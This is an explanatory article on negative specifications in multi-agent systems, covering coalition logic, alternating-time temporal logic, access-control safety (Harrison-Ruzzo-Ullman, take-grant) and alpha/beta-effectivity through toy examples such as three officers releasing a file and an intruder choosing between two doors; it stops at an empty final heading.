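# Negative specifications in multi-agent systems: requirements that no agent or coalition can force a bad state

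## What does it mean that no coalition can force a bad state?

A negative specification requires that a given agent or group of agents be unable to force a given bad outcome. A system meets it if the group has no way of acting that guarantees the outcome regardless of what everyone else does. For example, a company might require that no single clerk can send a large payment, or an election authority might require that no small group of officials can change the count. Logicians, game theorists and computer scientists who verify systems by proof study such requirements, and they use "can" and "force" in an exact sense that is narrower than the everyday one.

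### Agents, states and joint actions

A multi-agent system is a set of agents who act in a common environment. *Logic-based specification and verification of multi-agent systems* (Goranko, 2024) lists computer networks, distributed systems and stock markets among its examples. An agent need not be a person. In the models of *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman), the players represent the components of a system and its environment, so a program, a sensor or a network attacker can each count as an agent.

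A small example, RELEASE, has all the parts of the standard model. Three officers decide whether to release a confidential file. Each officer simultaneously approves or refuses, and the file is released if at least two approve.

The agents are N = {1, 2, 3}, and the states are *pending*, *released* and *withheld*. Each agent has at least one available action in every state. At *pending*, each officer can approve or refuse. In the other two states the matter is closed, so each officer can only wait, and the state stays the same. (This is a common way to model a play that has ended. In *Logics for Reasoning About Strategic Abilities in Multi-player Games*, Bulling, Goranko and Jamroga (2015) let every player pass for ever at a final position.) The last part is an outcome function, o, which fixes the next state from the current state and the actions of all the agents. Three officers with two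 actions each give eight combinations at *pending*. Four of them lead to *released*: the one with three approvals and the three with exactly two.

The outcome function is deterministic, so once every agent has acted there is exactly one next state. If chance matters in the real system, a modeller can add an agent to represent it. *Logic for Social Software* (Pauly, 2001) does this for drawing a card from a face-down deck, making Nature a second player who picks the card.

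A coalition C is any set of agents, whether or not they trust each other or have met. For example, officers 1 and 3 form a coalition. A single agent also counts as a coalition, as does the empty set. The set N of all agents is the grand coalition. A joint action of C is one action for each member of C, chosen at the same moment.

### Forcing an outcome in one step

Let φ be any statement that is true or false at each state, such as "the file is out". Write a for a joint action of C, b for a joint action of all the agents outside C, and o(s, a, b) for the state that follows s when they act in this way. Then C can enforce φ at s if:

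> C has a joint action a such that φ is true at o(s, a, b) for every joint action b of the others.

The order of "there is" and "for every" matters because C needs one choice that works against everything the others might do. It is not enough for C to have a choice that works in each case if that choice has to change with what the others do.

Pauly gives a three-player game that satisfies one of the two conditions but not the other. Player 1 picks the top or bottom row of a table, player 2 picks the left, middle or right column, and player 3 picks which of two tables to use. Player 2 can get a particular outcome by playing the middle column against the top row or the left column against the bottom row, whichever table player 3 picks. So player 2 can always get the outcome if they know player 1's row, but they can't enforce it without knowing, because no single column works against both rows.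 Players 1 and 2 can enforce it together by agreeing on the bottom row and the left column.

A negative specification denies that C can enforce something, so its meaning comes from negating the definition. This takes three steps:

1. There is no joint action a of C that yields φ against every b.
2. So each joint action a of C fails to yield φ against at least one b.
3. So for every joint action a of C, there is a joint action b of the others such that φ is false at o(s, a, b).

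φ is non-enforceable by C when, for every joint action of C, the other agents have a reply under which φ fails. *A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) defines an operator for this same condition, read as "C is unable to ensure φ".

A "reply" to a exists if the outcome function takes at least one combination containing a to a state where φ is false. The agents act at the same moment, so nobody outside C sees a before choosing b. As Wang stresses, the reply may differ from one a to the next, and whether the others could settle on a single reply in advance is a separate question. Alur and colleagues picture the test as an imaginary game in which a protagonist first chooses for every member of C, and an antagonist, who has seen those choices, then chooses for everyone else. C can enforce φ if the protagonist can win this game.

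Counting approvals is enough in RELEASE. The table lists the approval totals that can result from each way one or two officers can act at *pending*, depending on how the others act.

| Choice of the coalition | Possible total of approvals | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| One officer approves | 1, 2 or 3 | *released* or *withheld* |
| One officer refuses | 0, 1 or 2 | *released* or *withheld* |
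| Two officers both approve | 2 or 3 | *released* only |
| Two officers both refuse | 0 or 1 | *withheld* only |
| Two officers split | 1 or 2 | *released* or *withheld* |

Release takes two approvals from the three officers. No single officer can force or prevent it, because the other two can both refuse or both approve. Any two officers can force the release by both approving, or prevent it by both refusing, whatever the third does. RELEASE therefore meets the requirement that no single officer can force the release, but fails the same requirement for pairs.

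This is a worst-case test. Bulling and colleagues describe the agents outside C as a collective adversary, without assuming anything about their rationality or goals. Suppose officers 2 and 3 have approved every request for twenty years. Officer 1 could be almost certain that the file will go out, but still could not force it, because the model allows the other two to refuse. This is much of the reason that "C can enforce φ" is a strong claim and its denial is a weak one.

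### Forcing an outcome over many steps

Most bad states are more than one step away. Alur and colleagues give the example of a train and a gate controller at a railroad crossing. The train starts outside the gate, where it can stay or request entry. The controller can grant, deny or delay a request. After a grant, the train can enter or give the grant up. Entering the gate from the start therefore takes at least three steps: request, grant, enter. Even together, the train and the controller can't put the train in the gate in one step, so looking only one step ahead from the start doesn't show who controls entry.

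A play is an infinite sequence of states in which each state follows from the one before by some combination of actions. A strategy for an agent is a rule that assigns an available action to every finite sequence of states that can have occurred so far, and a strategy for a coalition C is one such rule for each member. A strategy for C is usually consistent with more than one play, because the other agents can act as they like at each step. C can enforce a property of the play if C has a strategy such that every play consistent with that strategy has the property.

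Three operators cover the cases that matter most here:

- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X φ: C can enforce that φ holds at the next step.
- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F φ: C can enforce that φ holds at some time, now or later.
- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G φ: C can enforce that φ holds always, from now on.

With X, the definition reduces to the one-step definition, because only the strategy's first action matters. With F, φ can come true at different times in different plays. The other agents may be able to delay it, but not forever.

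The basic negative specification is ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩F *bad*, where ¬ means "not". It is true at a state if, whichever strategy C adopts, at least one play that agrees with the strategy never reaches a bad state. A different requirement, ⟨⟨N∖C⟩⟩G ¬*bad*, says that the agents outside C have a strategy of their own that avoids bad states. ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩F *bad* is false for every coalition at a bad state, because F includes the present moment.

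The empty coalition has a use in such formulas. It has no choices to make, so its one trivial strategy leaves every play possible, and ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G φ is true exactly when φ holds at every point of every play. This allows a requirement to cover the whole life of a system and not just its first moment. One of the requirements that Alur and colleagues write for the crossing is that, whenever the train is outside the gate, the controller cannot force it in. In the notation above, with an arrow for "if … then", it reads:

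> ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G (*outside* → ¬⟨⟨controller⟩⟩F *in gate*)

The requirement holds. At the start the train can refrain from asking, and if it already has a grant it can give it up, so for every strategy of the controller there is a play in which the train stays out. The train cannot force its entry from the start either, since the controller can deny every request. Together they can get the train in by the three steps above.

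In TWO DOORS, a second small example, the agents have opposed aims. An intruder outside a building picks one of two doors to enter, and at the same moment a guard picks one to watch. If they pick the same door, the guard catches the intruder. If they pick different doors, the intruder gets inside and at the next step opens the vault, whatever the guard does. Opening the vault is the breach. The model has two agents and four states: *outside*, *caught*, *inside* and *breach*. Each agent has two actions at *outside*, and of the four combinations, two lead to *caught* and two to *inside*. The states *caught* and *breach* repeat forever. The negative specification for the intruder is ¬⟨⟨intruder⟩⟩F *breach*.

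The notation has two independent origins. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman came to it from the verification of computer systems. The temporal logics of the time could express that a property holds in every run of a system, or in some run. That suits a closed system, whose state alone determines its behaviour. An open system's behaviour also depends on its environment, so one can also ask whether the system can choose its actions so that a property holds whatever the environment does. To express this, they introduced alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), with the double brackets ⟨⟨C⟩⟩. They presented it at a conference in 1997 and published the full version in 2002.

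In social choice theory, the study of collective decisions such as votes, a coalition is "effective" for a set of outcomes if it can guarantee that the result lies in the set. Pauly's Coalition Logic turns this notion into a logical operator for a single step. Pauly wrote the operator as ⟨C⟩φ in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (1999), and as [C]φ in *Logic for Social Software* and *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002). Bulling and colleagues point out that Coalition Logic amounts to the part of ATL that uses only ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X, so one notation can serve for both.

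### Unable, forbidden, unwilling

The formula ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩F *bad* means that coalition C is unable to force a bad state, not that it is forbidden to. For example, anyone who has the key to a vault can still open it despite a rule against doing so.

Abilities and rights obey different laws, as an example of Pauly's shows. Alice and Bob enter a room with one empty chair. Each may have the right to sit on it, but they cannot both be able to force their way onto it. If each had an action that guaranteed them the chair whatever the other did, both could act at once, and both would have to end up on a chair that seats only one.

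But a designer can sometimes turn a statement about rights into one about abilities. In another of Pauly's examples, Abelard and Eloise each own a white shirt and a blue one. Each has the right to choose the colour of their own shirt, but neither has the right to settle alone whether the two shirts match. Pauly writes the second condition as a negative specification: neither person can force a match or a mismatch. A simple procedure with these properties is to have both choose a shirt at the same moment. Whatever Abelard puts on, Eloise's choice may match it or not, and vice versa. The procedure needs no rule against settling the matter alone, because neither person has an action that would do so.

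Being unable to force a state also differs from being unwilling to force it. In Wang's illustration, a locked door makes a person unable to enter, not merely unwilling. The models above contain no preferences, so what the agents want cannot affect what they can enforce. Even if officers 1 and 2 would rather resign than release the file, ⟨⟨{1, 2}⟩⟩X *released* is true at *pending*, and a requirement that no pair can force the release fails. This is usually the right result for a security engineer, since someone may bribe or replace an officer without changing the procedure.

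Whether a coalition can force a bad state is a separate question from whether that state occurs. A coalition may be able to force a bad state and never do so, so a long record without incidents does not establish a negative specification. A bad state can also occur even though the coalition could not force it. In an example from Bulling and colleagues, a prisoner named Frank has a key to his cell and the passwords for both exits. Charlie, a guard inside the prison, sees every attempt and can warn the guard at the exit. Frank alone cannot force an escape, because Charlie may give the warning, so ¬⟨⟨Frank⟩⟩F *escaped* is true. But Frank has bribed Charlie to keep quiet. If Charlie does, Frank escapes, even though the formula was true at the start.

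## Why are safety and security requirements so often negative?

People who want to keep a system safe can often name the harm they fear but can't list every way it could happen, so they write a requirement that rules out the harm itself. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder described the aim of a secure computer system as preventing all unauthorized use of information, which they called "a negative kind of requirement". By unauthorized use they meant reading or changing information without permission, or stopping the people entitled to it from using it.

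### One demonstration against every possible attempt

One of Saltzer and Schroeder's examples is an airline's booking system. A reservation agent can book and cancel seats for people whose names the agent supplies. A boarding agent can also print the whole passenger list, which the airline may want to keep from reservation agents. It's easy to show that a boarding agent can print the list, by having one print it, but much harder to show that a reservation agent can't get it. That requires ruling out every sequence of commands the agent might type, every program the agent might write and every fault the agent might wait for. Even a thousand failed attempts to get the list wouldn't rule out all of these.

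Saltzer and Schroeder linked this "negative quality" to the poor state of security at the time. Testers had tried to break into many general-purpose systems, and each attempt showed that users could write programs that got unauthorized access. Even systems designed with security as an important objective had such flaws.

Everyday use rarely exposes such flaws. People complain when a program fails to print a list they want, but a program that would also print the list for an unauthorized person still works for authorized users, so nobody notices the flaw until an unauthorized person tries. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore recommended inspecting protection software line by line and keeping it small enough to make that possible.

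Ian Sommerville writes in O'Reilly's *13.3 Security requirements*, a section of his textbook *Software Engineering*, that safety and security requirements are both often "shall not" requirements, which define unacceptable behaviour instead of functions. He considers security harder, partly because a safety engineer can assume that nobody is trying to cause an accident, while a security engineer has to assume deliberate attacks. An attacker may arrange a combination of events that would almost never arise by chance. The definition of non-enforceability also allows for this, since it covers every strategy of the coalition, including those that nobody would find by accident.

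Someone still has to identify the harms to rule out. Voas and Laplante (2010), in *Effectively Defining "Shall Not" Requirements*, describe hazard mining, a process for doing this that starts when engineers first gather requirements and continues through integration and testing. O'Reilly's *12.2 Safety requirements*, also from Sommerville's book, uses an accident at Warsaw Airport to show what can go wrong without such work. The braking system of an Airbus failed although its software did exactly what the specification said. The specification had left out a rare situation. A requirement that names the bad outcome also covers situations missing from a list of correct responses, though engineers still have to find out what those situations are.

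### Stating the requirement positively

Some analysts advise against negative requirements. TechWell's *Debate* (2012) accepts that views differ but calls it "highly preferable" to define systems by what they can do. There is a good practical case for this, because a programmer can build a function and a tester can try it out, whereas "no outsider shall ever read the accounts" gives neither of them a place to start.

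Saltzer and Schroeder recommend one kind of positive statement. Under their principle of fail-safe defaults, the system refuses all access except what someone has explicitly permitted. The airline would name the people who may print the passenger list, and the system would refuse everyone else. Mistakes are easier to notice this way. If the airline forgets to include a boarding agent, the agent can't print and soon complains. If the airline instead named the people to exclude and forgot one, that person could print, and the mistake might go unnoticed for years.

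A positive rule means the same as the negative one it replaces if the harm can only result from an action that the system checks every time. In that case, "only people on this list can print" is equivalent to "nobody else can print".

A positive rule loses the meaning of the requirement when people can reach the harm by combining permitted actions. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a file of salaries from which users may obtain statistics but no individual figure, and they note that statistical tests may reveal what direct access does not. Suppose ten salaries average $14,000, and the nine other than Smith's average $13,500. The totals are $140,000 and $121,500, so Smith earns $18,500. The user has learned an individual salary even though the system released only averages, as the positive rule allows.

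The meaning can also get lost when the rule refers to actions and the requirement refers to people. In RELEASE, the example with three officers and a confidential file, the designer might write "the system shall release the file only after two approvals". This applies another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, separation of privilege: if different people hold the two keys, no single deception or breach of trust is enough. They note that the same principle applies to a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command. But if officer 1 knows officer 2's password, officer 1 can enter both approvals. The system still follows the rule, although one person can now force the release. The negative version, that no single officer can force the release, is false in this case, so checking it would show the designer the problem.

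### Safety properties of runs

Computer scientists have an exact definition of "a bad thing never happens", and it is easy to confuse with a negative specification. Leslie Lamport introduced the idea of a safety property in 1977, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave it a general formal definition. An execution, or run, is an infinite sequence of states, like a play in the models above. A property is a set of runs, and a program has the property if all the program's runs belong to the set. A property P is a safety property if it meets this condition:

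> Every run outside P has a finite opening part that no continuation can turn into a run in P.

Every violation therefore happens at an identifiable point, and nothing that comes later can repair it. In an example from RWTH Aachen lecture slides, a drinks machine must never have released more drinks than customers have paid for, and the sequence *pay, drink, drink* breaks this rule at the second drink. Alpern and Schneider's examples include mutual exclusion, which means two processes never execute their critical sections at the same time. "Safety" here is a technical term for a kind of property, so the bad thing need not be an accident.

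A liveness property, by contrast, says that something good eventually happens. No finite run can violate it, because the good thing might still happen later. A program that is required to finish may still do so after running for a year. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property of runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, total correctness combines the safety property that a program never stops with a wrong answer and the liveness property that it eventually stops.

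Safety properties suit testing and monitoring. A tester can refute one by finding a single bad run. A run-time monitor, a program that watches a run as it unfolds, can report a violation as soon as it happens. Good runs never prove the property, because the program may have other runs that the tester hasn't seen.

### Why a single run does not settle what a coalition can force

The specification ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩F *bad* differs from a property of runs because it concerns what coalition C can force. In a variant of RELEASE, officer 1 decides alone and the votes of officers 2 and 3 have no effect. From *pending*, the variant has the same two runs as RELEASE. In one the file is released and stays released, and in the other it is withheld and stays withheld. Any property of runs therefore holds in both systems or in neither. Yet officer 1 can force the release in the variant but not in RELEASE, so no property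 of runs expresses the requirement that officer 1 cannot force the release.

A tester therefore learns little from a single run. If the run reaches the bad state, agents outside coalition C may have helped, as the bribed guard helped Frank out of prison. If it avoids the bad state, C may not have used its power. To refute the requirement, a tester needs a winning strategy for C, one that leads to the bad state whatever the other agents do.

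The grand coalition is an exception. When C is the grand coalition N, no agent is left outside to help or resist, so any run that reaches the bad state shows that N can force it. Therefore ¬⟨⟨N⟩⟩F *bad* holds exactly when no run reaches the bad state, which is a safety property. An engineer can require this when the state is bad whoever brings it about, as with two trains on the same stretch of track. But the three officers are there so that the file can be released when two of them agree, and a rule that it must never be released would defeat that purpose. To make an outcome possible for some groups and impossible for others, the requirement has to mention the group.

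Several runs together can show whether an agent or coalition can force an outcome, if the tester also records who did what. For officer 1 in RELEASE, two runs are enough. Officer 1 approves in one and refuses in the other, the other two officers refuse in both, and the file stays in each time. Whichever action officer 1 takes, the others can keep the file in, so officer 1 cannot force the release. The tester also needs two runs to show that officers 1 and 2 can force it together. Both approve in each run, officer 3 approves in one and refuses in the other, and the file goes out each time.

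The proof of inability depends on knowing that officer 1 can only approve or refuse. If officer 1 has a stolen password, the tester has missed an action and the conclusion is wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same difficulty when they warned that a proof of security has to show that someone has anticipated every possible threat.

Longer plays are also far harder to test exhaustively. An agent who picks one of two actions at each of ten steps, and sees another agent's two-way choice after each step, can face 1,023 different situations and so has 2^1023 strategies. One run may show that many of them fail, but there are too many to test one by one. Proofs of inability therefore usually come from an algorithm that works on the model, which a later section describes.

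A successful break-in can be better evidence than a run of RELEASE. If the attacker faces only a program with fixed responses, the attack is a winning strategy, because nobody else has a choice to make. But if the attack worked because an employee opened an attachment, we can't tell from that run whether the attacker could have got in had the employee deleted it. To find out, the tester would have to repeat the attack against the employee's other possible choices.

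Monitoring has a similar limit. In TWO DOORS, the example with an intruder and a guard, the intruder cannot force a breach from *outside* but can force one from *inside*. A monitor could sound an alarm when the system reaches *inside*, but only if someone has already used the model to work out that the intruder can force a breach from there. The alarm would also come too late, because the intruder can then open the vault whatever the guard does.

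A designer can sometimes avoid this problem by monitoring a stricter property of runs that implies the inability. "The file never goes out without approvals from two different officers" is a safety property if the record includes the votes. If it holds in every run, and each officer is always free to refuse, then no single officer can force the release. But the monitor must be able to tell the officers apart, which it can't do in the case of the stolen password.

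Wang claims that many important specifications for multi-agent systems are "naturally negative", meaning they require that some agent or coalition cannot force an undesirable state. The literature on requirements supports only part of this claim. It shows that negative requirements are common, but many "shall not" requirements concern what the system itself does. These are safety properties of runs and don't involve coalitions. Research on access control supports the claim better because it covers what particular users can obtain by acting together.

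### Who can get hold of a right?

Saltzer and Schroeder ask a question that looks simple: "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" To answer it, an administrator would check whether O'Hara has access now, then whether O'Hara can change the list of people who have access, then whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) turned this into a mathematical problem. It models a system as a table with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell holds the subject's rights over the object. The table can be changed by a fixed list of commands, which check that certain rights are present and then can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. In one example, a process named Sam creates a file called Data and becomes its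 owner. Sam then uses a command that works only for owners to give another process, Joe, the right to read Data.

A command leaks a right if it puts the right in a cell that did not contain it. A table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands leads to a leak. Sam's gift to Joe is a leak by this definition, although nothing is wrong with it. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest deleting Sam from the table before testing whether it is safe, along with anyone else whom Sam trusts not to pass the right on. The test then shows whether the remaining subjects could spread the right further among themselves.

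The remaining subjects in effect form a coalition C, while the trusted subjects do nothing. Suppose staying idle has the same effect as being absent from the table. Then C cannot force a leak if the table is safe, because the trusted subjects can respond to any strategy by staying idle. Even if the table is unsafe, C may be unable to force a leak, because an owner who is present might revoke a right before anyone passes it on.

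Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such system and every starting table, whether the table is safe. Their proof uses Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. No algorithm can tell for every Turing machine whether it will ever reach its final state. For any given machine, Harrison and colleagues construct a protection system that imitates it:

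- One subject stands for each cell of the tape, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell. If the machine is reading that cell, they also record the machine's current state.
- Each command carries out one move of the machine. It checks for the current state and symbol, deletes them, and enters the new ones in the right places. When the machine reaches a fresh part of the tape, a command creates a new subject.

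The right that stands for the final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decided safety for all protection systems could therefore decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

Even with this result, people can prove that a particular system is safe, and some restrictions make the general problem decidable. One such restriction is that no command can create anything, though the problem is then still PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. But Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* list safety as undecidable even for monotonic systems, in which nobody can delete a right or destroy a subject or object.

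If each command performs only one operation, the problem is again decidable, and Saltzer and Schroeder's asymmetry also applies to proofs. If a table is unsafe, one can prove it by listing the commands that lead to the leak, and a list of reasonable length always exists. Harrison and colleagues thought that probably no proof method can guarantee proofs of similar length for safe tables.

Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found that the proof for these one-operation systems wrongly treated commands that delete or destroy as irrelevant. They repaired the proof, and the result stands. They also noticed that the definition of a leak counts a right as new if it was missing just before the command. If an owner deletes Joe's right to read a file and later restores it, the restoration counts as a leak, even though Joe had the right at the start.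 Tripunitara and Li think Harrison and colleagues probably meant a right missing from the starting table, and showed that safety in this sense is also undecidable.

Other researchers studied one small, fixed set of rules, called the take-grant model. It uses a diagram with arrows from each subject to the things it has rights over. A subject with a "take" right over something can copy that thing's rights for itself, and a subject with a "grant" right over something can give it copies of the subject's own rights. Subjects can also create new things and remove their own rights. Under these rules, fast algorithms can decide whether a right could spread from one place to another if everybody cooperated.

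The assumption of full cooperation doesn't fit theft well, so *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) defines theft as a transfer in which nobody who held the right at the start grants it to anyone. The original holders may still help in other ways, because a thief might trick them. Snyder proved that a thief who lacks the right can steal it only if they can get a "take" right over someone who holds it.

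Snyder also calculated how many subjects must actively take part in a transfer. Suppose Bob can read a file, Cid has a take right over Bob and a grant right over a mailbox, and Ann has a take right over the mailbox. Cid copies Bob's right to read the file and grants it to the mailbox, and Ann takes it from the mailbox, so she can now read the file. The transfer needs two conspirators, Ann and Cid, and Bob does nothing.

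To find the smallest number of conspirators in general, Snyder draws a second diagram with one point for each subject. A line joins two subjects if one can pass rights to the other, directly or through something like the mailbox, where one can leave a right and the other can pick it up. The smallest number of conspirators is the number of subjects on the shortest path that starts with the recipient, or someone who can grant to the recipient, and ends with a holder of the right, or someone who can take from a holder. Here the path runs from Ann to Cid. *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Bishop, 1996) finds the corresponding number for passing on information and uses it to narrow down who could have taken part in a theft.

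Snyder's number, the minimum number of conspirators a transfer needs, gives a negative specification for every smaller coalition. No such coalition can force the transfer, because everyone else may stay idle. A coalition that has the minimum number can't necessarily force it either. For example, Ann and Cid fail if Bob gives up his right to read the file before Cid copies it.

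## How much does such a requirement guarantee?

A group smaller than Snyder's minimum number of conspirators can still obtain a right if others choose to help. The requirement ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩F *bad* therefore gives limited protection. A designer who needs more can write one of two stronger requirements in the same notation. From strongest to weakest, the three are:

- Impossible, ¬⟨⟨N⟩⟩F *bad*: even all the agents together cannot bring about a bad state.
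- Preventable, ⟨⟨N∖C⟩⟩G ¬*bad*: the agents outside C have a strategy that keeps bad states from ever occurring, whatever C does.
- Non-enforceable, ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩F *bad*: C has no strategy that leads to a bad state whatever the others do.

### Each requirement implies the next

The formulas ¬⟨⟨N⟩⟩F *bad* and ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬*bad* express the same requirement, since each is true exactly when no play reaches a bad state. Wang proves this equivalence for a single step.

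Suppose a bad state is impossible, meaning that no play reaches one. The agents outside C have at least one strategy, since every agent has an available action in every state, and any strategy they pick prevents a bad state.

Now suppose the agents outside C have a strategy τ that prevents bad states. If C also had a strategy σ that forces a bad state, C could follow σ while the others followed τ. The resulting play would contain a bad state because of σ and no bad state because of τ, which is a contradiction. So C has no such σ, and the bad state is non-enforceable.

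For a single step, Wang's *Beyond Ability* (2026) derives the same conclusion from two general laws of coalitional power. The first, superadditivity, is that if two coalitions with no members in common can each enforce something, together they can enforce both. The second is that no coalition can enforce a contradiction. If C could enforce φ and the others could enforce ¬φ, then all the agents together could enforce both φ and ¬φ, which the second law rules out.

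Neither implication holds in reverse. In RELEASE, officers 2 and 3 can stop officer 1 from releasing the file by both refusing, but the file can still be released if all three approve. In TWO DOORS, the intruder cannot force a breach, because the guard may be watching whichever door the intruder chooses to try first. The guard cannot prevent a breach either, because the intruder may take the unwatched door.

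| Requirement | RELEASE, officers 1 and 2 | RELEASE, officer 1 | TWO DOORS, intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bad state is impossible | fails | fails | fails |
| The others can prevent it | fails | holds | fails |
| The coalition cannot force it | fails | holds | holds |

TWO DOORS is a version of matching pennies, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin at the same moment. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Wang uses matching pennies to prove that when a coalition cannot force an outcome, its opponents may be unable to force the opposite too. In TWO DOORS, the guard has a door that stops the breach for each door the intruder might take, but no single door works against both.

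### Moving in turn and moving at once

A game is determined if, whenever coalition C cannot enforce an outcome, the other agents can enforce its failure. In a determined game, preventable and non-enforceable mean the same thing. Finite games in which the agents move one at a time and see every earlier move, as in chess, are determined.

To see why, call a state *lost* if C can force a bad state from it. Suppose the play has reached a state that is not lost.

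- If a member of C has the move, every available action leads to a state that is not lost. Otherwise C could take an action that leads to a lost state and force a bad state from there, so the present state would already be lost.
- If an outsider has the move, at least one available action leads to a state that is not lost. Otherwise C could force a bad state whatever the outsider did, and again the present state would already be lost.

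The outsiders can therefore keep the play out of lost states forever by always choosing an action of the second kind that leads to a safe state. Every bad state is lost, so this also keeps the play out of bad states.

The argument fails when agents move at the same time. In TWO DOORS, *inside* is lost and *outside* is not. Whichever door the guard watches, the intruder's choice decides whether the next state is *caught* or *inside*, so the guard has no action that is certain to keep the play out of lost states.

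Pauly (2001), in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, proves a general form of this result. In a game without simultaneous moves, one player, the "local dictator", decides the next state at each stage. A coalition can then force play to end in a given set of outcomes exactly when the other players cannot ensure that play either never ends or ends outside that set. Pauly also gives a two-player game with simultaneous moves in which this equivalence fails.

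A designer can sometimes choose which kind of game the agents play by controlling what they see before they act. In the earlier example, Abelard and Eloise each pick a white or a blue shirt, and neither can force a match if they pick at the same moment. Peleg (1998), in *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, compares this procedure with one in which the second person sees the first person's shirt before choosing, and so can force a match by copying it. In TWO DOORS, the guard could prevent the breach if a camera showed the guard, in time to get there, which door the intruder had taken. If the intruder could instead see where the guard stood before choosing a door, the intruder could force the breach. Both versions have the same doors and actions as the original and differ only in what the agents know when they choose.

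Whether a procedure leaves such a gap may also depend on which outcomes count as bad. For two players, game theorists have a test that covers every division of the outcomes into good and bad. They write the game as a table of outcomes, with a row for each strategy of one player and a column for each strategy of the other. Each player plans a reply to every strategy of the other. The table is "tight" if, for every pair of plans, one from each player, at least one outcome can arise under both. TWO DOORS fails the test because the intruder's plan "take the other door" leads only to *inside*, and the guard's plan "watch the same door" leads only to *caught*.

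*Polynomial algorithms computing two lexicographically safe Nash equilibria in finite two-person games* (2021) proves that a table is tight exactly when, however the outcomes are divided into wins for one player and wins for the other, one of them can force a win. *A three-person deterministic graphical game without Nash equilibria* (2016) states that every finite chess-like game has a tight table. So if two parties act in turn and in full view of each other, then for any bad outcome the designer names later, one of them can either force it or prevent it.

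### Alpha- and beta-effectivity

Social choice theorists describe the gap with two notions of power. Bulling and colleagues call a coalition alpha-effective for a set of outcomes X if it can enforce X in one step. They call it beta-effective for X if, for every joint action of the others, it has a joint action that leads to an outcome in X. Alpha-effectivity implies beta-effectivity, but the reverse does not hold, because a beta-effective coalition's choice of action may depend on what the others do.

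Let X be the set of outcomes without the harm. "The others can prevent the harm" means that the agents outside C are alpha-effective for X, while "C cannot force the harm" means only that they are beta-effective for X. The guard in TWO DOORS is beta-effective for keeping the intruder out, but not alpha-effective.

Vannucci's *Finite ß-Playable Effectivity Functions* describes beta-effectivity as power that depends on a coalition's ability to predict what the other side will do. This is a useful way to read a negative specification. If C cannot force the harm, the others could stop it, provided they knew C's strategy in advance and could coordinate a response. A guard, for example, would need a reliable informant to have this power.

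Bulling and colleagues describe beta-effectivity as the ability to "prevent" undesired outcomes, but this is weaker than preventability in the sense of ⟨⟨N∖C⟩⟩G ¬*bad*. *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*, by Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini, comes closer to the stronger sense when it explains alpha-effectivity as a "negative" power, the power to make sure that nothing outside X occurs. Bulling and colleagues also note that a coalition is alpha-effective for X exactly when the remaining agents are not beta-effective for the outcomes outside X. They attribute this equivalence to strategic games being determined, but it follows from the definitions by negation alone, and it holds in TWO DOORS, which is not determined in the sense used here.

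### Harm that nobody forces

The main objection to ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩F *bad* as a safety requirement is that the harm can happen even when the requirement holds, as when the bribed guard lets Frank escape. It can also happen without a bribe, since officer 2 in RELEASE might approve officer 1's request by pressing the wrong button, or without reading it, or because officer 1 is a friend. In each case, the file is released if officer 1 approves too.

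Wang offers the formula for AI systems, among other uses. For an AI system H, the formula that H cannot ensure harm describes a limit on what the system can bring about by itself. Wang considers this stronger than observing that no harm is occurring now, but warns against reading it as "a complete safety guarantee", because some combinations of actions may still lead to harm.

The problem is worse when a modeller treats chance as an agent. Suppose a clerk can start a fire that destroys an archive 99 times in 100, and Nature, an agent outside the clerk's coalition, decides whether the fire spreads. The clerk cannot force the loss of the archive, because Nature may stop the fire from spreading. The specification therefore holds, although hardly anyone would call the archive safe. The modeller could move Nature into the clerk's coalition, which changes the requirement to "the clerk cannot destroy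 the archive even with perfect luck". That is often too strict, because the requirement then fails even if the fire would spread only once in a billion times.

The objection shows that non-enforceability is usually the wrong requirement for a designer who only wants to prevent the harm. If nobody ever has a good reason to bring the state about, the designer should try to make it impossible. But then nobody can bring it about in an emergency either.

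Preventability suits a designer who controls the agents outside C, or can at least instruct them. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007) point out in *Concurrent Reachability Games* that a winning strategy in a game between a controller and the system it controls is also a strategy for running the controller. A proof that the agents outside C can prevent the harm can therefore supply their instructions. At the railroad crossing, the instruction is to deny every request, which keeps the train out of the gate. The instructions help only if the agents follow them, and an agent who is able to prevent an accident may still fail to do so, for example by falling asleep.

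Non-enforceability suits requirements about how power is shared. Suppose Alice and Bob each show one side of a coin to settle who gets a theatre ticket, and Alice gets it if the sides match. The draw is fair only if Alice cannot force a match and Bob cannot force a mismatch. Preventability would be a defect here, because if Bob could prevent Alice from winning, he could guarantee himself the ticket. Neither player can force either result, a condition that Wang calls full inability.

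### An intruder who tosses a coin

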